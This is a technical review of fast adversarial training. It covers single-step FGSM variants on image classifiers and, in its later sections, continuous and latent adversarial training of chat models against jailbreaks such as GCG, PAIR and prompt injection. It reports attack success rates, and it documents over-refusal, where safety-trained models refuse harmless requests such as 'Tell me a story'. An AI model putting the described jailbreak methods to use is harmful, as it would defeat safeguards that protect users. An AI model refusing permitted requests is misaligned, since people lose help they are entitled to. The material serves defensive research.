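This example uses an image of four pixels, a budget of 8 brightness levels and a loss gradient of (27, −8, 8, −1) that is the same at every input. The random draw, on a scale from −1 to 1, is (0.5, −0.5, −0.25, 0.75). RS-FGSM multiplies the draw by 8 and N-FGSM by 16, while R+FGSM uses only its signs. Here, ZeroGrad starts from the clean image and sets one gradient entry to zero, and Lp-FGSM uses p = 4.

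| Rule | Calculation | Perturbation | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 8 × signs | (8, −8, 8, −8) | 16.0 |
| R+FGSM, α = 4 | (4, −4, −4, 4) + (4, −4, 4, −4) | (8, −8, 0, 0) | 11.3 |
| RS-FGSM, α = 10 | (4, −4, −2, 6) + (10, −10, 10, −10), then clip | (8, −8, 8, −4) | 14.4 |
| N-FGSM, α = 8 | (8, −8, −4, 12) + (8, −8, 8, −8) | (16, −16, 4, 4) | 23.3 |
| ZeroGrad | 8 × signs of (27, −8, 8, 0) | (8, −8, 8, 0) | 13.9 |
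| Lp-FGSM, p = 4 | cube roots (3, −2, 2, −1), scaled to an L4 length of 8 | (7.3, −4.9, 4.9, −2.4) | 10.4 |

All the rules change the perturbation's direction and length. FGSM moves the fourth pixel by the full 8 levels, although this contributes only 2% of the rise in the loss. The sign of such a small gradient entry is also the least reliable, because a slight change in the gradient can flip it. ZeroGrad and Lp-FGSM therefore move the pixel less or not at all.

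On a real network, the noisy methods also take the gradient at a different point each time, so the network can no longer resist the training attack by distorting the loss only around the clean image.

### The random step as a shorter perturbation

Wong and others thought that the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion disagreed because they found that PGD training worked equally well when every pixel value moved by exactly ε. They thought that the random start mainly shortens the perturbation.

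They prove that the expected L2 length of an RS-FGSM perturbation can't exceed FGSM's. With d pixel values, the expected squared length is

$$d\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\right).$$

With α = 1.25ε, an RS-FGSM perturbation is typically 0.89 times as long as an FGSM perturbation. At a budget of 8/255, that is about the length of an FGSM step of 7/255. A shorter perturbation makes the linear estimate of the loss more accurate, because the second-order error grows with the square of the length.

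If RS-FGSM helps only by shortening the perturbation, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work as well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds, stopping each run early. Against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 45.35% for FGSM with the shorter step, 45.60% for RS-FGSM, and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step.

The two perturbations are also about equally strong, which makes this a good control. On a linear loss, we can work out how much each rule raises the loss on average, relative to FGSM:

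| Rule | Typical L2 length (FGSM = 1) | Average rise in a linear loss (FGSM = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| R+FGSM, α = 0.5ε | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| FGSM with a step of 7/8 ε | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| RS-FGSM, α = 1.25ε | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| N-FGSM, noise up to 2ε | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| The same, but clipped to ε | 0.82 | 0.50 |

RS-FGSM delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. In these experiments, it raised the largest usable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. It also collapses at smaller budgets if the step is too large. Shortening the perturbations also limits robustness, because the network doesn't train against full-sized ones. At 16/255, RS-FGSM training with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, compared with 30.65% for PGD-10.

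### Noise separated from the attack

N-FGSM's perturbations are typically 53% longer than FGSM's, yet training remains stable at budgets where FGSM and RS-FGSM collapse. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that noise helps only by shortening the perturbation. De Jorge and colleagues argue that earlier methods limited the noise and the gradient step to one shared budget. More noise left less room for the gradient step, so nobody had tested strong noise with a full step.

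They varied the noise and the step size separately on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, without clipping. The table lists their robust accuracies, again under 50-step PGD with 10 restarts, beside typical perturbation lengths calculated from their formula, $\sqrt{d(k^2/3+\alpha^2)}$, where $k$ is the largest noise value and $\alpha$ is the step size.

| Noise limit k | Step α | Typical length (FGSM = 1) | Robust accuracy |
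|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ε | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| 0.5ε | ε | 1.04 | 47.9% |
| 0.5ε | 1.25ε | 1.28 | 0.0% |
| ε | 1.25ε | 1.38 | 49.7% |
| ε | 1.5ε | 1.61 | 0.0% |
| 2ε | ε | 1.53 | 48.1% |
| 2ε | 1.25ε | 1.70 | 49.8% |

The total length of a perturbation doesn't determine whether training collapses. Training collapsed with a perturbation 1.28 times as long as FGSM's, but not with one 1.38 times as long that contained more noise. The length of the gradient step still matters, because for a given amount of noise, a large enough step makes training collapse again. Without noise, larger steps didn't help.

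Shortening also can't explain the difference between N-FGSM and FGSM if length is measured only from the noisy image, where N-FGSM takes the gradient, to the end of the step. This is arguably the right measure for N-FGSM, because the linear estimate only has to hold over that distance, but the step is the same length as FGSM's.

Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave almost the same results as uniform noise, so the noise doesn't need a particular distribution. Increasing the noise also lowers clean accuracy less than increasing the gradient step does. At α = ε, doubling the noise limit from ε to 2ε lowered clean accuracy from 81.6% to 80.6%. Raising the step to 1.25ε with the noise limit still at 2ε lowered it to 76.5%.

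Clipping the N-FGSM perturbation back to the budget significantly lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it more as the noise increased. De Jorge and colleagues measured how far the gradient step moved the final image from where noise alone would put it, and found that clipping removed part of that movement. On a linear loss with noise of up to 2ε, clipping halves the average rise in the loss, as the earlier table shows. Clipping therefore weakens the attack as well as shortening the perturbation. This supports leaving the perturbation unclipped, but doesn't explain much about why noise prevents a collapse.

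De Jorge and colleagues count another experiment as support for noise. They multiplied each RS-FGSM perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1, which prevented a collapse at every budget and gave higher robust accuracy than Kim and colleagues' search along the FGSM direction. But the random factor also halves the average size of the perturbation, and that could explain the results.

### Robust accuracy at larger budgets

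The difference between the methods is small at 4/255 and large at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs, with three seeds per method, and tested each network at its training budget:

| Training | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RS-FGSM | 66.1% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
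| ZeroGrad | 67.3% | 47.1% | 37.6% | 27.4% | 13.1% |
| GradAlign | 67.1% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 34.5% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 67.1% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| PGD-2 | 67.6% | 49.6% | 43.3% | 38.1% | 9.6% |
| PGD-10 | 68.3% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matches or slightly beats GradAlign with about a third of the training compute. Its robustness holds under AutoAttack as well as PGD. With AutoAttack, N-FGSM reaches 44.4% accuracy and GradAlign 44.1% at 8/255, and they reach 19.0% and 18.4% at 16/255. PGD-10 training remains better, and its lead over N-FGSM grows from 1.2 points at 4/255 to 4.6 at 16/255.

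ZeroGrad also avoids a collapse, but its robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. At 16/255 its clean accuracy is 75.4%, compared with 63.2% for N-FGSM. This is probably because dropping more gradient entries weakens the training attack, since de Jorge and colleagues had to choose a new share of entries to drop for each budget.

Noise can also stabilise other single-step methods. GAT, which adds a penalty to the training loss, had 14.9% robust accuracy at 12/255 with its original attack and 38.7% with the N-FGSM step. At 8/255, GAT with the N-FGSM step reached 51.8%, about the same as PGD-10 in the table.

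The default noise of 2ε isn't always enough. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a wide residual network needed 4ε. On SVHN at 12/255, the smaller network needed 3ε, and for the wide network, shortening the gradient step worked better than adding more noise.

The two sides of the dispute explain different results. Andriushchenko and Flammarion show that shortening the perturbations is enough to reproduce the benefit of RS-FGSM at 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues show that noise can also prevent a collapse without shortening them. They suggest that strong noise keeps the loss nearly linear around each image, and their plots of networks trained with N-FGSM show an almost flat slope without the distortion seen after FGSM training. However, the plots come from the end of training, so the near-linear loss could be a result of avoiding the collapse. Their ablations also don't separate the effect of taking the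 gradient at a noisy point from the effect of training on a noisy image. Adding the noise only after computing the gradient at the clean image would separate them.

### The noiseless Lp step

Mehouachi and Jabari try to get the same stability without noise. They start from the observation that training with L∞ perturbations of 8/255 collapsed, while training with L2 perturbations of 32/255 didn't. But on a CIFAR-10 image, an FGSM perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 norm about 14 times as large as 32/255. De Jorge and colleagues found that L2 training also collapses when the perturbations are much larger than usual, so using the L2 norm doesn't by itself prevent collapse.

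Mehouachi and Jabari found that training with a fixed p was either weak or at risk of collapse. At p = 2 or 4, robust accuracy was only 20–40%. Training collapsed somewhere above p = 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10, and at p = 16 on CIFAR-100. They therefore choose p separately for each image at every step, based on the shape of that image's gradient.

Let θ be the angle between the FGSM and L2 directions, which is wide when a few pixels dominate the gradient. The method aims for an angle of (1 − β)θ instead, where β is a small setting, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. It finds the exponent from

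$$q=1+\frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta}-1\right),\qquad p=\frac{q}{q-1}.$$

The entropy gap ΔH measures how unevenly the gradient's size is spread over the pixels. For the four-pixel gradient above, θ is 41 degrees and ΔH is 0.91, so the rule gives p ≈ 74 for β = 0.02 and p ≈ 16 for β = 0.1. The calculation uses only the gradient that FGSM already computes, so it adds almost no training time.

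Mehouachi and Jabari propose that training collapses when the gradient becomes concentrated in a few pixels while the attack still moves every pixel by the full amount. In their CIFAR-10 run, concentration rose sharply as the collapse began. They suggest that noise may help because adding it to a concentrated gradient usually spreads the gradient out, provided the noise is larger than enough of the small entries. But they prove this for noise added to the gradient itself, and concede that noise added to an image may not spread the gradient out.

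Lowering p changes both the length and direction of the perturbation. For CIFAR-10, an L32 perturbation can have at most 78% of FGSM's L2 length, and an L16 perturbation at most 61%. The method may therefore prevent the collapse because its perturbations are shorter. Rescaling the Lp step to FGSM's length would show whether the new direction helps by itself.

On a wide residual network, adaptive Lp-FGSM did slightly better than N-FGSM under AutoAttack, with 42.4% compared with 41.7% at 8/255, and 25.9% compared with 22.5% at 16/255. The comparison at 16/255 may favour the Lp method, because N-FGSM used its default noise of 2ε instead of the 4ε that de Jorge and colleagues needed for this kind of network and budget.

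Under PGD, the reported lead at 16/255 was much larger, 37.2% to 25.1%. However, the PGD and AutoAttack results can't all come from the same networks, because RS-FGSM at 8/255 has 0% accuracy under PGD but 35.8% under AutoAttack, which is the stronger test. The change in the lead therefore doesn't show how much PGD overstates the Lp method's robustness, but the AutoAttack figures are safer to compare.

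On ImageNet, Lp-FGSM had 19.8% robust accuracy under PGD at 6/255, compared with 17.1% for N-FGSM. Mehouachi and Jabari took the N-FGSM figure from the earlier paper, which used a different learning-rate schedule, so this gap may not come from the attack step alone.

### The FastAT benchmark

Differences in networks and training schedules make such comparisons unreliable. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements the main fast training methods in one program to remove these differences. Its results for the two CIFAR datasets have 21 entries, including two versions of PGD training.

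Every method trains the same 18-layer residual network for 100 epochs with the same optimiser, learning rates and image augmentation, and without extra data. The protocol includes label smoothing and weight averaging. After training, the program selects the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out validation images. Pan and Yao report averages over three seeds. They don't state the perturbation budget, but Mehouachi and Jabari, who ran the benchmark's code, give it as 8/255.

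The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for the methods in this section and three leading single-step methods. The Lp results come from Mehouachi and Jabari's own runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 (FGSM = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 3.52 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 1.47 |
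| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 1.31 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 1.33 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 2.81 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 0.97 |
| Lp-FGSM | 46.77% | 24.27% | – | 1.02 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 25.00% | 18.15% | 0.96 |
| PGD without averaging | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 3.48 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 0.95 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1.00 |

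N-FGSM comes within 2.7 points of PGD with averaged weights on CIFAR-10 and within one point on Tiny-ImageNet, while taking less than 30% of the training time. It also beats PGD without averaging, but that comparison is unfair because N-FGSM uses averaged weights. Averaging alone raised PGD's score by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, which is more than the gap between N-FGSM and RS-FGSM.

The best single-step methods almost match PGD in less than half the time. FGSM-PGI starts from gradient information saved in earlier iterations, and LIET removes information about the label from the perturbation. Both also penalise differences between the network's outputs at the start and the end of the attack step. FGSM-PGI saves time but needs a lot of memory, using 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet compared with 4.6 GB for N-FGSM.

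Pan and Yao say that the rankings are broadly similar across datasets, but NuAT ranks second on CIFAR-10 and last on the other two. Choosing a method from CIFAR-10 results alone would therefore be risky.

### Effects that the shared protocol can't separate

Methods compared under a shared protocol use the same network, data and training length, but the leading ones combine several changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each change. To test the effect of such additions, Mehouachi and Jabari added a noisy start and a penalty on output differences to Lp-FGSM. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 46.77% to 49.62%, close to the leading methods, while training time rose to 1.42 times that of FGSM.

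They then replaced the Lp step with an FGSM step and kept the two additions. One of three runs collapsed, and the other two averaged 49.34% accuracy. The additions therefore account for most of the accuracy, and the Lp step seems mainly to add stability. Three runs are too few to estimate how often either version collapses.

The benchmark also scores each run at its best checkpoint, which can come from before a collapse. Plain FGSM, which collapsed in all of Pan's weight-drift runs, still scores 37.28% on the benchmark, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Lp-FGSM's score of 24.27% on CIFAR-100 likewise comes from a checkpoint before its collapse late in training.

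Using the same training settings for every method may favor some of them. GradAlign's usual penalty weight for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 0.2, but de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to 0.632 to prevent a collapse on a longer schedule. Pan and Yao don't describe how they tuned the settings specific to each method. They also helped to develop LIET and several other highly ranked entries, so they may have known better how to set those up. The code is public, so others can check the settings.

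A ranking of methods at one perturbation budget may not hold at another. In experiments by de Jorge and colleagues, ZeroGrad was one point behind N-FGSM at 8/255 and almost 15 points behind at 16/255.

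## Experiments with language models: perturbing embeddings during training

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can therefore only add, remove or replace whole tokens, and can't make the kind of slight change that brightens a pixel in an image. The model's first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings can change by any amount, so developers can compute a gradient for them and train on small perturbations, as they do with images. But a perturbed embedding rarely matches a real token, so it isn't obvious that training on one helps a model resist attacks that use real text.

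### What the gradient shows about replacing a token

Let $e_a$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_b$ that of a possible replacement, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. To first order, the replacement changes the loss by

$$(e_b-e_a)\cdot g .$$

*HotFlip* (2017) used this kind of estimate to attack classifiers that read text one character at a time. One backward pass gives an estimate of the effect of every replacement. Without the gradient, an attacker would need a forward pass for each replacement, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out.

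The estimate can be badly wrong because tokens are far apart. Suppose that an embedding has two entries, $u$ and $v$, and that the loss is $u+2v-3v^2$. The current token is at (1, 0), where the gradient is (1, 2). The estimate predicts that a token at (2, 1) would raise the loss by 3 and a token at (2, 0) by 1. But the token at (2, 1) leaves the loss unchanged, so (2, 0) is the better choice. A gradient step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.20, but it ends at (1.04, 0.09), where there is no token.

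Attacks on text therefore use the gradient to choose promising replacements and then test them with forward passes. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt, typically tests 512 candidates at every step, so running it inside a training loop takes a lot of compute.

### Random and gradient-based perturbations in text classifiers

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, avoided the search by perturbing the embeddings directly. They took the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in a text and scaled it to an L2 norm of ε. They also normalised the embeddings, because the model could otherwise make the perturbation insignificant by learning embeddings with very large norms.

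They didn't offer the method as a defence, since the perturbed embeddings match no words and an attacker usually can't reach the embedding layer. Their aim was to make fewer errors on ordinary text. As a control, they replaced the gradient-based perturbations with scaled Gaussian noise. They tested the classifiers on film reviews from IMDB and on Wikipedia pages from DBpedia:

| Training perturbation | IMDB error | DBpedia error |
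|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39% | 0.90% |
| Random, labelled texts only | 7.20% | 0.85% |
| Random, labelled and unlabelled texts | 6.78% | – |
| Adversarial, labelled texts only | 6.21% | 0.79% |
| Virtual adversarial, which also uses unlabelled texts | 5.91% | 0.76% |

On IMDB, with labelled texts, random noise gave 16% of the improvement that adversarial training did. That is only about 48 more of the 25,000 test reviews classified correctly, which could be chance. Adversarial training classified about 250 more reviews correctly than noise did. When both methods used unlabelled texts, noise gave 41% of the improvement from virtual adversarial training. The DBpedia differences are too small to add much evidence, since the error was already 0.87% without perturbing or normalising the embeddings.

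Adversarial training also changed how the model represented real words. Without perturbations, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", because the two words appear in similar sentences. It was sixth with random noise and 19th with adversarial training. Miyato and colleagues explain that the model has to separate such words so that a small change to an embedding doesn't reverse the meaning of a sentence.

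In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) applied multi-step perturbations to larger pretrained models. PGD training normally uses only the last perturbed input to update the weights. FreeLB makes one update using the average of the weight gradients from all the attack steps, which backpropagation provides with almost no extra computation. The average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa-large. The improvement is small but notable, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images.

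An attack on embeddings is strictly stronger than an attack on text only if its norm limit is wide enough to include the changes that text can produce. Zhu and colleagues describe their embedding attack, FreeLB, as strictly stronger because it can also make changes that no text can produce. But FreeLB keeps its perturbations small to preserve the meaning of the sentence, so replacing a word may well exceed the limit.

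### Continuous adversarial training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some wordings still get a harmful answer. In 2024, Mantas Mazeika and others introduced R2D2, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests that include strings found by GCG. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the GCG search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings.

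Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. Training then minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$-\log p(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\log p(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log p(y_u\mid x_u).$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third preserves normal behaviour by training on harmless requests $x_u$ with useful answers $y_u$.

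The loss term for the harmful answer has no lower limit. Reducing that answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the loss by 6.9. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate training and made models refuse harmless requests, so they greatly reduced its influence once it fell below a cut-off.

Each token's embedding can move by an L2 distance of up to ε, which is set between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 average lengths apart, or 5 to 28 times ε, so a perturbation within this limit wouldn't turn one into the other. However, the attack moves every token in the prompt at once, so the combined effect may still be as large as that of replacing one token.

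The table shows results on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. PAIR is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered.

| Model | GCG success, before → after CAT | PAIR success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
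| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% |

Robustness to embedding perturbations carried over well to GCG, which adds real tokens, but much less reliably to rewritten requests.

The perturbations were necessary for this gain. Xhonneux and colleagues also developed CAPO, a variant that compares the model's answers with those of the original model and needs no harmless training data. CAPO reduced GCG's success on Gemma by 52.5 points, while the same fine-tuning without perturbations reduced it by 2.5. This comparison doesn't show whether the perturbations had to follow the gradient. Testing that would require a control with random perturbations of the same size, as in the 2016 experiment.

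Training with a single gradient step worked about as well as training with ten in this test, reducing GCG's success by 62.5 points. On images, single-step training can collapse and leave a model open to multi-step attacks. GCG was the only attack tested, so the result doesn't rule out a similar weakness to multi-step attacks on the embeddings.

Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, and suggest that embedding attacks could replace GCG in evaluations. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all versions of Gemma. The correlation also covers only GCG, and the results for PAIR show that resistance to one text attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

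*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for the transfer. For simplified transformers with linear attention, it derives an upper limit on the error that an attack on the original input can cause. The limit falls as the radius of the embedding perturbations used in training grows. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which determine how far a change in the input moves the embedding and should be neither too large nor too small.

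### Perturbing hidden activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, perturbed the model's hidden activations instead of its embeddings. They wanted to prevent failures that developers hadn't found and so couldn't include in the training data. They reasoned that later layers represent more abstract concepts, so one perturbation there could correspond to many different inputs. Their attack raised the loss on the desired answer without aiming for a particular bad answer.

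Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a specific harmful answer to aim for. If $f$ is the part of the model before the perturbation and $h$ the part after it, the attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(h(f(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon .$$

The program then trains the model to refuse despite the perturbation. To make the model resist harmful requests, the program perturbs layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own L2 limit. It perturbs only the activations at the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the training update use different answers.

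Perturbations to activations have no standard size limit like the 8/255 used for images. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses an L2 limit of 6.0 and 16 steps, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses 2.0 and 8 steps. The norms of activations differ between models and layers, so these numbers don't show which attack is stronger.

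On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues compared ordinary refusal training with the same training plus embedding and latent perturbations. The perturbations lowered PAIR's success rate from 14.3% to 3.3% and GCG's from 3.9% to 0.9%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.9% to 61.3%. Because they added both kinds of perturbation at once, this comparison doesn't show how much the latent ones contributed.

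### The cost compared with discrete attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues count 20 forward and backward passes for one embedding attack and 2,570 for one GCG attack in R2D2. Over a whole training run, R2D2 uses 299 times as many passes as CAPO and 708 times as many as CAT.

In some comparisons, computing time falls by less than the number of passes. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. *MixAT* (2025) lists 16 hours on eight GPUs for R2D2 and under seven hours on two for CAT, about a tenfold difference in GPU-hours. GCG's forward passes can run in large batches, which probably reduces the computing time per pass. Even a tenfold reduction makes repeated experiments much more practical.

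### Later tests on real text

The 2024 evaluations reported each attack separately, but a real attacker can try several. *MixAT* therefore counts a request as broken if any of seven methods gets a harmful answer, one of which is simply to ask directly. It also proposes a training method that first rewrites the request in real text and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. Its tests use 40 harmful requests, and 250 harmless ones from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusal:

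| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | Any method succeeds | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, no defence | 85% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| CAT | 5% | 42.5% | 70% | 50.8% |
| Rewritten requests only | 55% | 15% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0% | 15% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, no defence | 70% | 82.5% | 100% | 99.2% |
| CAT | 5% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
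| Latent training | 27.5% | 42.5% | 75% | 78.8% |
| Rewritten requests only | 67.5% | 50% | 85% | 71.6% |
| MixAT | 5% | 7.5% | 15% | 40.4% |

Training on embedding perturbations mainly protected against GCG, while training on rewritten requests gave more protection against attacks that rewrite the request. Combining them worked much better than either alone. Generating all the attacks in advance on the original model, rather than as the model changed during training, doubled the share of requests on which at least one attack method succeeded from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr, and raised it from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

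The figures for latent training are less certain. On Llama 3 8B, at least one method broke 40% of requests on the latent-trained model its developers released, but 67.5% on a version retrained with their public code.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that continuous training searches thoroughly around each training prompt but covers too few prompts. They use a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position, to write natural prompts that would lead to a given harmful answer. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT to these prompts. They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests:

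| Training | GCG | Random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

CAT stopped almost all GCG attacks and random variations, but natural prompts still broke the model on most requests. This version of CAT limited the number of steps but not the norm of the perturbation, so a small ε can't explain the failure. Training on perturbations that start from one wording may not prepare the model for a very different one.

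DAT has an advantage partly because its training prompts come from the same kind of generator as the attack that broke the other models. Against GCG and random variations, it did no better than CAT. Comparing DAT with training on diffusion-written prompts alone better shows the gradient's effect. Adding embedding perturbations reduced the success rate of random variations from 88% to 0%, while the success rate of diffusion-written prompts rose from 23% to 32%.

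Developers can also train on real text throughout. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in documents or web pages. Searching for attacks in text is slow, so they ran the search for many training examples at once. Another language model wrote each attack and repeatedly improved it, without using the input gradient. This training reduced the success rates of three attacks that adapt to the defended model by factors of 1.5 to 14.5, compared with an earlier defence trained on fixed text attacks.

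### Usefulness and excessive refusal

Multiple-choice benchmarks can miss a large loss of usefulness. In Hu and colleagues' tests, CAT lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU score only from 63.8% to 63.7%, but lowered its XSTest score from 66.0% to 46.4%. Latent training lowered the XSTest score to 44.4%. Undefended Llama 3 8B answered 98% of XSTest requests in *MixAT*'s evaluation, so the two papers must measure compliance differently, and their scores aren't comparable.

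Xhonneux and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how benchmarks are run. Standard MMLU tests omit chat formatting, and a model may refuse only when that formatting is present. When it was included, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions and R2D2 refused 308, while the original model refused none. R2D2 also refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". Most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands, so it had partly learned to refuse commands.

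Greater resistance to attacks doesn't always make a model less willing to answer harmless requests. MixAT was more robust than CAT on both Zephyr and Qwen2.5 14B, but it answered more harmless requests on Zephyr and 12 percentage points fewer on Qwen. Developers can also adjust this balance after training if they store the weight changes separately. *MixAT* multiplied these changes by factors from 0 to 1.5 and found that larger factors lowered attack success but made refusals more common. Factors between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

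A model trained against prompt injection doesn't have to learn to refuse, because the right response is to ignore the hidden instruction and complete the user's task. Chen and colleagues report no noticeable loss on nine benchmarks after training on text attacks. Part of the over-refusal seen after training with perturbed embeddings may therefore come from teaching the model a single stock refusal, rather than from the perturbations themselves.
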